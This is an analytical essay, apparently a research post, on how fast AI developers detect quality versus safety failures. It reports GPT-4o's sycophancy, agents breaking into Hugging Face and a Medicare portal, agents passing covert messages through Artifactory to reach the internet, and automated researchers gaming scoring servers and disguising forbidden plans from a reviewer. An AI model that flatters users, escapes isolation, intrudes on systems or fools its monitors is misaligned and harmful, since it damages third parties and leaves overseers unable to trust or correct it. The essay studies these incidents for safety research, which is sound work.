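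Here θ is the weight of the previous stage's output, and σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily that output can replace human effort. They estimate that θ is about 0.75 and σ about 0.25, which makes r equal to 3.

Autocomplete is the simplest case because it only helps with writing code. Its users wrote 228% more lines, so X is 3.28, and the formula predicts that the number of files they changed would grow by a factor of 1.54. Putting 1.54 back into the formula gives the growth in commits, and so on:

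| Stage | Measured gain from autocomplete | Gain from the formula |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +228% | starting point |
| Files changed | +51% | +54% |
| Commits | +36% | +30% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +19% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +13% |
| Releases | +10% | +9% |

By this formula, even an unlimited supply of code would raise releases by less than 10%, unless the tool also helped with later stages. Coding agents do help with later stages, for example by opening pull requests, and their gains there are larger than the formula predicts. The formula is deliberately simple, with two parameters fitted to five measured gains, so it illustrates a bottleneck but does not prove that one exists. If it is roughly right, though, a benchmark that scores only the writing of code measures a stage where further improvement would add little to releases.

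More software did not lead to more use either. The number of new apps on Apple's App Store rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month to about 100,000 by April 2026. But the total number of ratings that each month's new apps received in their first three months stayed roughly flat. The share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from 79% to 86%.

Poor quality is one possible reason. Another is that people have limited attention and struggle to find new apps, in which case the figures are weak evidence about the AI tools. Demirer and colleagues can't tell these explanations apart, and their data exclude software that companies write for their own use. Downloads are close to what a developer ultimately wants, but they depend on so much besides the code that they are a poor guide to which model is better.

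### Delay against directness

The measurements differ in how long they take and in how closely they track useful work:

| Measurement | Time to a result | What it shows | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic tests | minutes | whether the code passes | faulty tests, remembered answers, bad style |
| Maintainers' verdicts | about five months after the newest model's release, in METR's study | whether a project would accept the code | fixes that would improve after feedback |
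| Randomised trials | about half a year | time saved on real tasks | people and tasks that depend most on AI |
| One company's records | ten months to reach the target | how much work the company merged | what the work was worth |
| GitHub records | five to seven months after adoption | whether more software came out | whether anyone wanted it |
| App-store records | three months after launch | whether people used the software | why they did or didn't |

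Some of this delay is avoidable. A maintainer can judge a short fix fairly quickly, so a company that kept reviewers on staff could presumably get their verdicts on a new model within days. But it cannot hurry developers who need months to learn a tool, or customers who have not yet found an app.

AI companies improved their models without waiting for these studies. Anthropic had replaced the models that Becker and colleagues tested before they published their trial in July 2025. Maintainers' complaints about code quality had become less common between Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.5, months before METR reported them. If slow feedback limited the speed of capability research, progress should have stalled while researchers collected it.

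Demirer and colleagues provide further evidence that models became more useful even without users gaining experience. Among the earliest adopters of Claude Code, the gain in commits shrank and then settled while Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 were Anthropic's best models, and rose sharply after Opus 4.5 arrived in November 2025. They attribute the rise mainly to better models. Everyone in this group gained experience over the same period, so learning could have contributed, but gradual learning would not normally produce a sudden jump.

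He and colleagues are more cautious about the effect of new models. They found jumps in output after three model releases, but they also found an equally large jump in August 2025, when there was no release. They could not separate the effect of better models from that of the company's rapidly growing use of AI. The company had not recorded which model each developer used, so these results are a reason to doubt how much each release contributed, but weaker evidence that the releases had no effect.

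The companies may also have had faster sources of direct feedback than outside researchers did. Their own engineers use the models every day, and paying customers complain or leave. So progress without METR's trials doesn't show that offline evaluation was enough.

The slow studies mattered more for choosing research goals. A researcher who relied on SWE-bench would have considered GPT-5 and Opus 4 almost equal, with 61 and 60 passing fixes, and missed the difference in code quality that maintainers noticed. OpenAI stopped reporting one benchmark and withdrew its support for another after people examined individual tasks. Nobody has measured how much faster useful progress would have been if the companies had known about these problems sooner, so slow feedback may well have delayed it too.

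OpenAI now recommends benchmarks that experienced developers write specifically for testing models, and it uses some private tasks that trained reviewers grade by hand. This feedback is more direct, but slower and more expensive. AI agents can save some time by checking benchmarks for errors, as they did in the audit of SWE-bench Pro. But the agents flagged weak tests, which let incomplete fixes pass, in 4.1% of the tasks, while the human engineers flagged them in 9.4%.

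## Are safety failures found later than drops in quality?

People who say safety research has to wait for failures after release often assume that companies notice a drop in quality sooner. OpenAI and Anthropic have published dated accounts of both kinds of failure, which allows a rough comparison. A quality failure makes a product worse at its job, while a safety failure is one in which a model causes harm or acts against the intentions of its developers or users.

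Each failure has a start, a first warning, a date when the developer confirmed the cause and a date when it fixed the problem. The detection lag is the time from the start to the confirmation. Developers may then wait before telling outsiders, which delays others in learning from the failure.

### Three changes to Claude Code

In March and April 2026, users complained that Anthropic's Claude Code had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three separate changes in the software around the models.

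On 4 March Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort, which controls how long the model thinks, from high to medium. At high effort, some users had waited so long that the program seemed to have frozen. In Anthropic's own tests, medium effort was much faster on most tasks and slightly less intelligent. Users soon complained that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to see and change, but most people left it on medium, and on 7 April the company restored the higher default.

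Anthropic made the change on purpose and its tests had already shown the drop in quality, so it had no hidden cause to track down during those 34 days, and more sensitive tests would not have helped much. It misjudged how much users cared about speed compared with quality, and took a month to change its mind.

The next change, on 26 March, contained a bug. Anthropic temporarily stores recent conversations in a cache so that follow-up requests take less computing. The cache no longer held sessions that had been idle for over an hour, so Anthropic decided to save computing by clearing the model's old reasoning once when the user came back. Instead, the software cleared it again at every later turn. Claude kept working without a record of why it had made its earlier choices, which made it forgetful and repetitive. The bug probably also used up people's allowances faster, because the altered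 conversations no longer matched the cache.

The bug got past human and automated code review, several kinds of automated test and the staff's use of the program. It appeared only in sessions left idle, so a test that ran without a pause would never trigger it. Two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce, one on Anthropic's internal servers and one that changed how the program displayed reasoning. Anthropic took over a week to find and confirm the cause, and fixed the bug on 10 April, 15 days after releasing it.

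On 16 April Anthropic released its Opus 4.7 model, which tends to be wordy, with an instruction to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and most final answers to 100. Weeks of internal testing had shown no harm from the instruction. As part of the continuing investigation into the earlier complaints, Anthropic's staff then removed lines from the model's instructions one at a time and ran a wider set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

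Small drops like this are easy to miss. Suppose 3% means three percentage points on a benchmark where the model normally solves 70% of the tasks. By the rule of thumb for A/B tests, a developer would need about 16 × 0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 0.03² ≈ 3,700 tasks per version to detect the drop reliably, and SWE-bench Verified has 500. Running both versions on the same tasks reduces the number needed, but a narrow set of tests might still not include the kind of task that got worse.

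Anthropic began looking into complaints in early March, but at first it couldn't tell them apart from normal variation in user feedback. The three changes affected different people at different times, so together they looked like a vague general decline. Many staff were also using a version of the program meant for testing new features. Anthropic now says more staff will use the public version, and that it will be more gradual in releasing changes that might reduce intelligence.

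InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) describes an audit by one user, Stella Laurenzo, who analysed 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls. She found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem before editing to editing first. Anthropic's account doesn't confirm everything she claimed, but the symptoms she reported match the causes it found.

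A commenter quoted by InfoQ pointed out that a drop in quality is obvious to someone working directly with an agent but may stay hidden in an automated pipeline until several tasks later. As companies leave agents to work alone for longer, they may take longer to notice quality failures too.

Better models may shorten the lag. When Anthropic gave Opus 4.7 the faulty code change and the related code, the model found the caching bug, while Opus 4.6 didn't. This was easier than catching the bug in time would have been, because Anthropic already knew which change to examine. Anthropic also doesn't publish how many false alarms the model raises on sound code.

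### Anthropic's bugs of 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a similar, earlier case. Users began reporting worse answers in early August 2025, but the company opened an investigation only in late August, when the reports had become more frequent and persistent. It found three bugs in the systems that run its models.

From 5 August, Anthropic's servers sent about 0.8% of requests for its Sonnet 4 model to machines set up for much longer conversations. A routine change on 29 August made the error far more common, and it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour, on 31 August. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong machine, so some people had a consistently bad experience while others noticed nothing. Anthropic began deploying a fix on 4 September, 30 days after the bug began, and finished about two weeks later.

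On 25 August a faulty setting on some servers began to put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions and obvious errors into code. Anthropic withdrew the setting eight days later. At about the same time, new code for choosing the next token triggered a fault in a compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chips, and the model sometimes could no longer choose the most probable token. Anthropic reversed the change for its Haiku 3.5 model on 4 September and, after users complained, for Opus 3 on 12 September. Anthropic had just removed a workaround from December 2024 that had been hiding the compiler fault, because it believed the underlying problem was gone.

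A fault that affects few requests barely changes an average. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, the overall success rate would fall by only 0.08 percentage points if misrouted requests failed 10 points more often than the rest. By the rule of thumb for A/B tests, detecting that would take over five million requests per group (again assuming a baseline of 70%). Thai characters in an English answer are much easier to notice, though Anthropic was already investigating when they appeared.

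Anthropic gives other reasons for the delay. Its evaluations missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited when engineers could read conversations, especially ones that users hadn't submitted as feedback. These rules protect customers, but they make deployment feedback slower and less complete than the amount of traffic suggests. On 12 September, Anthropic announced in its status log, *Model output quality* (2025), that it had identified the root causes.

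Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations and continuous tests on the systems that customers use. Less than six months later, users were again the first to notice that Claude Code had got worse. The 2026 faults show that a company with fast benchmarks and many customers can take weeks to explain a drop in quality. They don't show that the new tests failed, because they were in a different part of the product.

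### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI found one of its best-known safety failures faster than Anthropic found most of these bugs. In April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered its users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

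OpenAI trains its models with several weighted rewards. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes intended to make better use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Say an honest answer scores 1.0 on the main reward and 0.5 on the thumbs reward, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the weights are m for the main reward and w for the thumbs reward, the totals are

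honest answer = 1.0m + 0.5w

flattering answer = 0.6m + 0.9w

The flattering answer wins whenever w is greater than m. Suppose a developer starts with m = 1 and w = 0. The honest answer would still win if the developer only raised w to 0.8 or only lowered m to 0.7, but making both changes would train the model to flatter.

Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, argues that reinforcement learning with several rewards will always optimize the simplest one, and that the reward based on users' thumbs ratings was probably too easy to exploit. He also quotes the AI researcher John Schulman, who thinks sycophancy probably arises when the person who wrote the question also judges the answer. Someone who asks whether their business plan is good may give a thumbs-up to "yes" even if the plan is bad.

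Before release, the update did well on OpenAI's offline evaluations, and the small number of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but they were mostly concerned about its tone and style, and none explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, although its published guidelines for model behaviour discouraged it and its researchers were already studying related problems such as emotional reliance. OpenAI gave the evaluation and A/B test results more weight than the testers' concerns and released the update.

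The A/B test was deployment feedback, and it was misleading. OpenAI's A/B tests measure ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and usage patterns. Since training had rewarded the model for earning good ratings, a test that counted good ratings was likely to favour the model whether or not its answers had improved. Chatbot Arena has the same weakness when a developer trains on its voters' preferences.

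In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the failure, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Long-term satisfaction should show more directly whether the model helps people, but it takes longer to measure.

OpenAI started releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday the company could see that the model was misbehaving. That night it changed the model's instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Lambert estimates that the whole episode lasted about 3.5 days.

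Live use therefore gave OpenAI misleading evidence before the release and revealed the mistake afterwards. OpenAI corrected it quickly because the flattery was common and easy to recognise, and the public backlash was large. A milder version of the problem may have lasted much longer, since OpenAI says it had been discussing sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while before the update, and the rollback restored an earlier version of the same model.

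Harm to distressed users is likely to take longer to find. It can build up over many conversations, and users who become dependent on a chatbot, or whose false beliefs it encourages, may rate its answers highly. The developer may learn of the harm only when a relative or doctor reads the conversations, and must then work out how much the chatbot contributed. OpenAI named mental health and emotional over-reliance as risks of the update but described no individual cases. In May 2025 it wrote that many people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, that this had been less common a year earlier, and that it had not been a primary focus for the company. OpenAI was therefore changing its safety work some time after people's use of ChatGPT had changed, though this does not show when anyone was harmed.

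### Agents that broke into other systems

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' computers during training or evaluation. These internal agents had fewer safeguards than the companies' public products.

The best-known case is the attack on Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the intrusion to 10 and 11 July, when agents taking a cybersecurity test found login credentials for the site and ran their own code on its servers. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July. An alert on 19 July led OpenAI to suspicious activity in its own systems, which it linked to Hugging Face the next day.

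Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI connected its own agents to the attack when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and learned that the site had already cancelled them. OpenAI made its role public the next day. The detection lag for the intrusion was 9 or 10 days, and Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI knew its agents were responsible.

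The behaviour behind the attack had started much earlier. On 12 May an agent left a note for other agents in Artifactory, a store of software packages on OpenAI's internal network. Agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart used Artifactory to exchange messages and reach the internet. An internal team saw some of this in late May. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a security tool raised an alert on 27 June, but the staff on call decided the evaluation did not need to stop.

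On 4 July the agents' activity brought Artifactory down. The people who handled the outage didn't know about the message board. By 8 July OpenAI had rebuilt the system and the agents had found another way to the internet. It took OpenAI 69 days from the first note to understand what was happening. As with Claude Code's effort setting, part of the delay came from people who had the evidence and judged it less serious than it was.

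OpenAI took longer to notice that one of its agents had broken into an Australian government website. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the dates from documents released to the Australian parliament. On 19 June, Australian time, an agent researching medical spending got into the statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public files. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after reviewing billions of training and evaluation runs, so detection took at most 54 days.

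OpenAI then waited until 10 September to email Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. The agency saw the email the next day, confirmed the weakness on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised the delay and that the Australian investigation will also examine why government systems did not detect the break-in. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that its agent accessed patient records.

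*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Anthropic's agents broke into three organisations, with the earliest incident in April 2026. Anthropic looked for such cases only after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. It began reviewing its test records on 23 July, found signs of trouble the same day and had identified all three cases by 24 July. The earliest had by then gone unnoticed for 12 to 16 weeks, depending on when in April it happened. Two of the organisations had not noticed anything themselves, and Anthropic had yet to reach the third when it published its account on 30 July.

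These companies' own logs already contained the evidence, so they did not need customers to reveal the problem. Anthropic found it within two days once someone looked, so the delay clearly came from how long it took for someone to read the logs. Cursor's staff had similarly discovered, by monitoring its coding agent, that the agent was avoiding risky edits. Anthropic's case also shows that one company's disclosure can help another detect a problem sooner, so OpenAI's 29-day wait before telling Australia may have delayed detection at other companies as well as the agency's work.

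### How many conversations does it take to see a rare failure?

Logs are less useful when a failure is so rare that a test may not contain it at all. If a fault occurs in each conversation with probability p, and the conversations are independent, the probability that n conversations contain no fault is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn)

For a 95% chance of seeing at least one fault, this must equal 0.05. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so

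n ≈ 3 ÷ p

A fault that occurs in one of every 100,000 conversations has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in about 300,000 conversations. This follows from the rule of three, which also means that if 1,000 test conversations contain no fault, the developer can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3 in 1,000.

The table applies the rule to several fault rates. The third column uses the 7,700 interactions that were enough to detect Cursor's improvement in the earlier A/B test example. The last column assumes one conversation a week for each of the 500 million people who, according to OpenAI, used ChatGPT weekly in spring 2025.

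| Fault rate | Conversations needed for a 95% chance of seeing one | Chance that 7,700 conversations contain one | Faults per week among 500 million conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | over 99.9% | 500,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 54% | 50,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 7% | 5,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 | 0.8% | 500 |

An A/B test large enough to detect a small gain in quality can easily miss a fault that would affect thousands of people every week after release.

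A product of that size would handle 300,000 conversations in about six minutes, but somebody still has to recognise the fault. If only one affected person in 100 reports it, the developer needs 100 times as many conversations, or 30 million, to have a 95% chance of receiving at least one report. That would take about ten hours, and the report would arrive among many ordinary complaints.

Automated monitoring helps, but reviewers have to check its false alarms. If 300,000 conversations contained about three real faults, a monitor that caught every fault and wrongly flagged one harmless conversation in 1,000 would also raise about 300 false alarms. A few reviewers could check those in a day or two. If the monitor caught only 10% of the faults, it would need ten times as many conversations to find three, and the reviewers would have ten times as many false alarms to check.

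The rule applies equally to quality and safety, but developers care about different rates. A company may reasonably release a coding model that makes a particular mistake once in 1,000 conversations, and it can check for that with 3,000 tests. If the fault were giving someone dangerous medical advice or attacking a stranger's server, one in a million might be too many. Confirming that the rate is below one in a million takes three million tests without a failure, 1,000 times as many. The harm a fault can do therefore affects feedback even where testing is safe, because researchers have to look for rarer faults when the harm is greater.

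Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude could have reached the internet and found that six of them, or about one in 23,500, led to a break-in. At that rate, by the rule of three, Anthropic would need about 70,000 such runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one break-in.

But the runs were not independent. Four of the six break-ins happened in the same test scenario and hit the same organisation, because the fictional target shared its name with a real company's website. Failures at OpenAI were also clustered. During the Hugging Face incident, 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board were among the 198, out of 898 in the test, that no OpenAI model had ever solved. A developer that tested only on solvable tasks might have done far more runs than the rule suggests and seen almost no failures. Where failures depend on unusual circumstances, running a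 wider variety of tests is more useful than repeating the same ones.

### Comparing the lags

The table measures the lag the same way for each dated case. Where a company gives the date of a fix but not of the confirmation, the lag shown is an upper limit, because the company must have found the cause by then.

| Failure | Kind and setting | Began | First warning | Cause confirmed | Fixed or stopped | Detection lag |
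|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code's lower effort | quality, released | 4 March 2026 | soon afterwards | known from the start | 7 April | none, but 34 days to reverse |
| Claude Code's caching bug | quality, released | 26 March 2026 | not given | by 10 April | 10 April | up to 15 days |
| Claude Code's brevity instruction | quality, released | 16 April 2026 | not given | by 20 April | 20 April | up to 4 days |
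| Claude's misrouted requests | quality, released | 5 August 2025 | early August | by 4 September | from 4 September | up to 30 days |
| Claude's stray characters | quality, released | 25 August 2025 | late August | by 2 September | 2 September | up to 8 days |
| Claude's compiler fault | quality, released | 25 or 26 August 2025 | not given | by 4 September | 4 to 12 September | up to 10 days |
| GPT-4o's flattery | safety, released | 24 April 2025 | before release | 27 April | 28 to 29 April | 3 days |
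| Hugging Face intrusion | safety, testing | 10 or 11 July 2026 | 16 July | 20 July | from 19 July | 9 or 10 days |
| Medicare portal break-in | safety, testing or training | 19 June 2026 | none known | by 12 August | 15 September, when the portal went offline | up to 54 days |
| OpenAI agents' message board | safety, training and testing | 12 May 2026 | late May | 20 July | from 19 July | 69 days |
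| Anthropic's test break-ins | safety, testing | April 2026 | none known | 24 July | 23 July | 12 to 16 weeks |

The quality failures lasted between 4 and 34 days before the company understood or reversed them, counting the 34 days for the effort setting. The safety failures lasted between 3 days and about 16 weeks. The Hugging Face intrusion falls within the range for quality, and OpenAI recognised GPT-4o's flattery about as quickly as Anthropic found the quality problem it caught soonest. The other three safety failures lasted longer than any of the quality failures.

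The median time to discovery is about 12 days for drops in quality and 54 for safety failures, but these figures are rough because they come from only eleven cases at two companies. The message board and the Hugging Face intrusion were also parts of the same episode. GPT-4o's flattery could count as a quality failure, since it made the answers worse, and counting it that way would make safety failures appear to take even longer to find.

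The comparison also mixes two settings. Every quality failure in the table happened in a released product, where customers complained. All of the slow safety failures happened in training or testing, where there were no customers and the organisations under attack often didn't notice. Only one safety failure in a released product has firm dates, and OpenAI found it in three days. The table therefore supports the idea that companies are slow to find safety failures, but it doesn't support the usual explanation that they have to wait for deployment.

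These are also only the failures that companies chose to disclose. Customers had already noticed the drops in quality, which gave Anthropic a strong reason to explain them publicly. A company can more easily keep quiet about a failure in a test, especially if the victim doesn't know about it.

In mid-September 2026 OpenAI published six more cases of concerning behaviour, all involving unreleased models, according to Kanchwala's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework*. In CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior*, the analyst Lian Jye Su called the new disclosure process a step in the right direction but pointed out that it is internal and voluntary.

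Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* gives discovery dates from 25 May to 9 August for the six cases, so OpenAI had known about them for five to 16 weeks before publishing them. OpenAI now aims to publish within six business days when a case is ready, and within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. The table leaves out all six cases because their detection lags can't be calculated without start dates.

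Some slow discoveries are also missing because they haven't happened yet. A failure that began in June 2026 and takes two years to find can't be counted until 2028. The known lags therefore underestimate the true ones for both kinds of failure, and probably more so for safety, where fewer people are in a position to complain. Quality failures can stay hidden too. Anthropic discovered the effect of its brevity instruction while investigating other complaints, and might have left it in place for much longer without that investigation.

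## Can safety research get fast feedback without deployment?

Some of those failures went unnoticed for months, but safety researchers don't always have to wait for customer complaints or for someone to read the logs, because many safety problems now have scored tests. In 2026, two overlapping teams at Anthropic gave AI agents such a test and left them to raise the score, much as a capability researcher works to lower a model's loss.

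### Training a strong model with a weak teacher

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave their agents the problem of weak-to-strong supervision. People may one day have to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. To imitate this, the researchers had a small, weak model label training examples, then trained a larger model on those labels, mistakes included. The aim is to get the larger model to perform as well as it would if trained on correct labels.

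The score is called performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − teacher) ÷ (ceiling − teacher)

Here "student" is the larger model's score after learning from the weak model's labels, "teacher" is the weak model's score, and "ceiling" is the larger model's score after learning from correct labels. If the teacher scores 60% and the ceiling is 80%, a student that scores 64.6% has a PGR of 0.23, and one that scores 79.4% has a PGR of 0.97.

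The main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people prefer. Both models were small, so each training run took less than two hours. Nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents worked in parallel and shared their findings and code. They could submit predictions to a scoring server as often as they liked.

Two of the researchers had already spent seven days tuning four published methods, and their best PGR was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, using about 800 hours of combined work and roughly $18,000. The comparison favours the agents, which worked far more hours than two people can in a week and could invent methods. They also saw their score after every attempt, so they could keep whatever happened to suit the test questions.

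The methods transferred only partly. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best one scored 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on coding, which was still twice the human result. Another scored 0.75 on maths but made coding worse. The researchers also tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, but the 0.5-point gain was too small to distinguish from noise. Anthropic describes this as the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had scored 0.78 on the chat task. If that is right, nobody has reported how the method that scored 0.97 performs at full scale.

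The agents also found ways to cheat that the researchers had not predicted. On maths problems, one noticed that the most common answer was usually correct, so it ignored the teacher and chose that answer. On coding problems, agents ran the code to see whether it worked. Some trained the same model from many random starting points, kept the luckiest result and used it to train the next model.

Agents could work out answers from the scoring server. Each question had two possible answers, so an agent could change one prediction, resubmit and see whether the score rose. Agents did this for the five questions they were least sure about. On a 1,000-question test with the accuracies in the example above, correcting one answer would raise the PGR by 0.005. Limiting submissions stopped such tricks only when the researchers allowed about ten across hundreds of hours of work.

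Some methods that exploited patterns in the maths and coding data also did well on harder questions meant to expose them, presumably because those questions contained the same patterns. Wen and colleagues therefore recommend trying each method on entirely new datasets. Capability researchers face the same problem when a model has learned the quirks of a benchmark.

### Reducing ten kinds of misbehaviour

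Weak-to-strong supervision might help people control future models, but its score doesn't show whether any model behaves well. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used agents to reduce misbehaviour itself. The ten failures they studied include deception, sycophancy, jailbreaks, power seeking, privacy violations, social bias and following instructions hidden in a document.

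Each failure had three to five public benchmarks. For each benchmark, the researchers calculated how much of the possible improvement a method achieved:

share of gap closed = (score after training − score before) ÷ (1 − score before)

They then combined the shares with a geometric mean, so an agent could not succeed by improving on one benchmark and neglecting the others. If a method closes 60% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third, the ordinary average is 40%, but the geometric mean is zero because it multiplies the shares together. A method also failed if it clearly lowered the model's scores on general knowledge, school mathematics or following instructions.

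Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure for up to 48 hours and tried roughly 150 methods per failure. For each one, an agent read earlier results, proposed the method, wrote the code and trained a small model for about 30 minutes on one chip. If all five ran for the full 48 hours, each method took one agent about an hour and a half on average, including reading and coding. This is as fast as most capability research that relies on small models.

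For all ten failures, the best method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. In almost every case, it reduced misbehaviour in Petri, an automated audit in which one AI system tries to provoke another into misbehaving over several turns. The gains also appeared in models up to 4.7 times as large. But when agents trained against a single benchmark, the improvement did not generalise. Fast feedback was useful here because people had first found several ways to measure the same failure.

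The team also paid 28 safety researchers to propose methods for seven of the failures, giving each up to eight hours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after 6.4 hours on average. On three of the seven, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero.

The experiment is better evidence for the value of a fast loop than for the agents' judgement. It doesn't show that the agents had better ideas, because the human researchers had one attempt each and never saw a score, while the agents could learn from about 150 attempts. Picking the best of 150 noisy scores also exaggerates how good the winner is, as picking the best of 27 chatbot variants does. If the methods were all equally good, the highest score would still be about 2.6 standard errors above the average.

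Chen and colleagues checked all 1,601 methods for cheating and confirmed it in 39, or 2.4%. In 26 of those cases, the agent resubmitted the same method, hoping to get a higher score by chance. Others built training data that imitated the benchmarks, or disguised a forbidden plan so that an automated reviewer would approve it. None of the methods they reported came from cheating. But the reviewer was Claude Opus 4.8, the same model as the agents, so it may have missed tricks that a different model or a person would have noticed.

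In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to improve the behaviour of an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model (158 versus 156 on the Epoch Capabilities Index). Sonnet 5 tested over 50 sets of training examples in about 60 hours. The best set, which had about 2,400 examples, raised the audit score to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released.

The 65% figure comes from the same audit that the training targeted, and that audit covered only the ten chosen failures. Anthropic has to deal with many others in its own training. Chen and colleagues also did not test whether the improvements would survive further reinforcement learning on other tasks, which matters because developers often add a lot of it.

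### Designing the test

In both experiments, people had already chosen how to score the results. Wen and colleagues conclude that designing evaluations is becoming the bottleneck in alignment research, because agents can already propose and run experiments cheaply. Chen and colleagues found that agents did no better when given a researcher's idea to start from, but those agents already had benchmarks to aim at.

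People seem to matter more when the task is to create the benchmark. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) reports that people still play a pivotal role when AI agents help build benchmarks, especially in coming up with ideas. It also introduces HackBench, which tests whether agents can locate reward hacks, and reports that current agents do this poorly. If so, developers can't yet rely on agents alone to check other agents' scores for reward hacking.

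Some failures have no benchmark because researchers don't know about them, or because they were too minor in earlier models to seem worth measuring. Chen and colleagues suggest training a model on the failures of past generations to predict which failures the next generation will have. That could help researchers find known types of problem faster, but past failures are a weaker guide to problems that appear only in much more capable models.

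### Safe tests and direct tests

Charlie Griffin (2026) of the UK's AI Security Institute thinks the two kinds of research differ in more than the number of available benchmarks. In *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, Griffin describes a trade-off between how direct a test is and how safe it is. For example, giving a new drug to patients is the most direct test, but a patient may die. Testing it in a petri dish is safe but may not predict its effects in people.

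Griffin gives three capability examples, each a way to train an AI system to be economically productive. The developer could reward it for profits in a pretend trading account, for profits in a real one, or for raising the value of a company by any legal means. Each method is more direct and riskier than the one before, but the risk rises gradually, and an irresponsible company could try even the last one several times. The table lists these examples alongside three safety tests.

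| Research | Test | What the developer can learn | What a bad result costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | a pretend trading account | whether the system profits in a simulation | computing time |
| Capability | a real trading account | whether it makes money | the money in the account |
| Capability | running a company | whether it does what an owner wants | the company, and possibly lawsuits |
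| Safety | a benchmark for deception | whether it deceives in ways the test covers | computing time |
| Safety | monitored use of a current model | how it behaves in real work | a break-in or other limited harm |
| Safety | giving real power to a system more capable than people | whether it can be trusted with that power | possibly a catastrophe that nobody can reverse |

Griffin argues, as Carlsmith does about second attempts, that nobody can deploy a misaligned superintelligence, watch the disaster and then correct the training. The alternative, training AI systems to produce research that looks good to human judges, is also risky because such research can be wrong.

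Griffin accepts that capability research also includes tasks that are hard to judge, such as writing a good document about company culture or finding a promising research idea. But a developer can eventually see whether the company made more money or the model did better on benchmarks. Even if these signals are rare and late, developers can use them to correct mistakes. Griffin claims only that collecting this feedback is fairly safe, not that automating capability research is, since that could produce a misaligned system.

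The argument is weaker for the models that exist now. Developers have released models that flatter people, cheat on tests and help with jailbreaks, observed the results, and trained later versions to do this less. Agents that broke into other organisations' computers in 2026 gave their developers direct evidence of misbehaviour in real systems, and the developers could survive the damage. Griffin's asymmetry depends on what happens between the fifth and sixth rows of the table.

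Griffin names two disagreements that could decide this question: how much research on current models can teach us about superhuman ones, and whether capabilities will grow smoothly or jump. If each model is only slightly more capable than its predecessor, a technique that stops working will probably fail mildly at first, and researchers can fix it. But if a model suddenly gains the ability to hide its intentions from its testers, the first failure could be severe.

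A reader replied to Griffin that progress has been rapid but very continuous, and that frequent releases have made the steps between models smaller. This is a good reason to expect evidence from one model to remain useful for the next. But small steps help only if developers pause at each one long enough to learn from it, and if dangerous behaviour grows as gradually as general ability. An agent might behave well while it would probably lose a confrontation, then change once it would probably win, even if that step in capability was as small as earlier ones.

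### Errors that more research may not correct

Bowkis and colleagues, also at the AI Security Institute, describe what could go wrong even if no AI system deliberately sabotages the research. They imagine a developer that uses each generation of agents to help judge whether the next is safe. For each new model, the agents and human researchers produce an overall estimate of the probability that the model is secretly pursuing goals of its own. If the estimate is low enough, the developer deploys the model, which then helps assess its successor.

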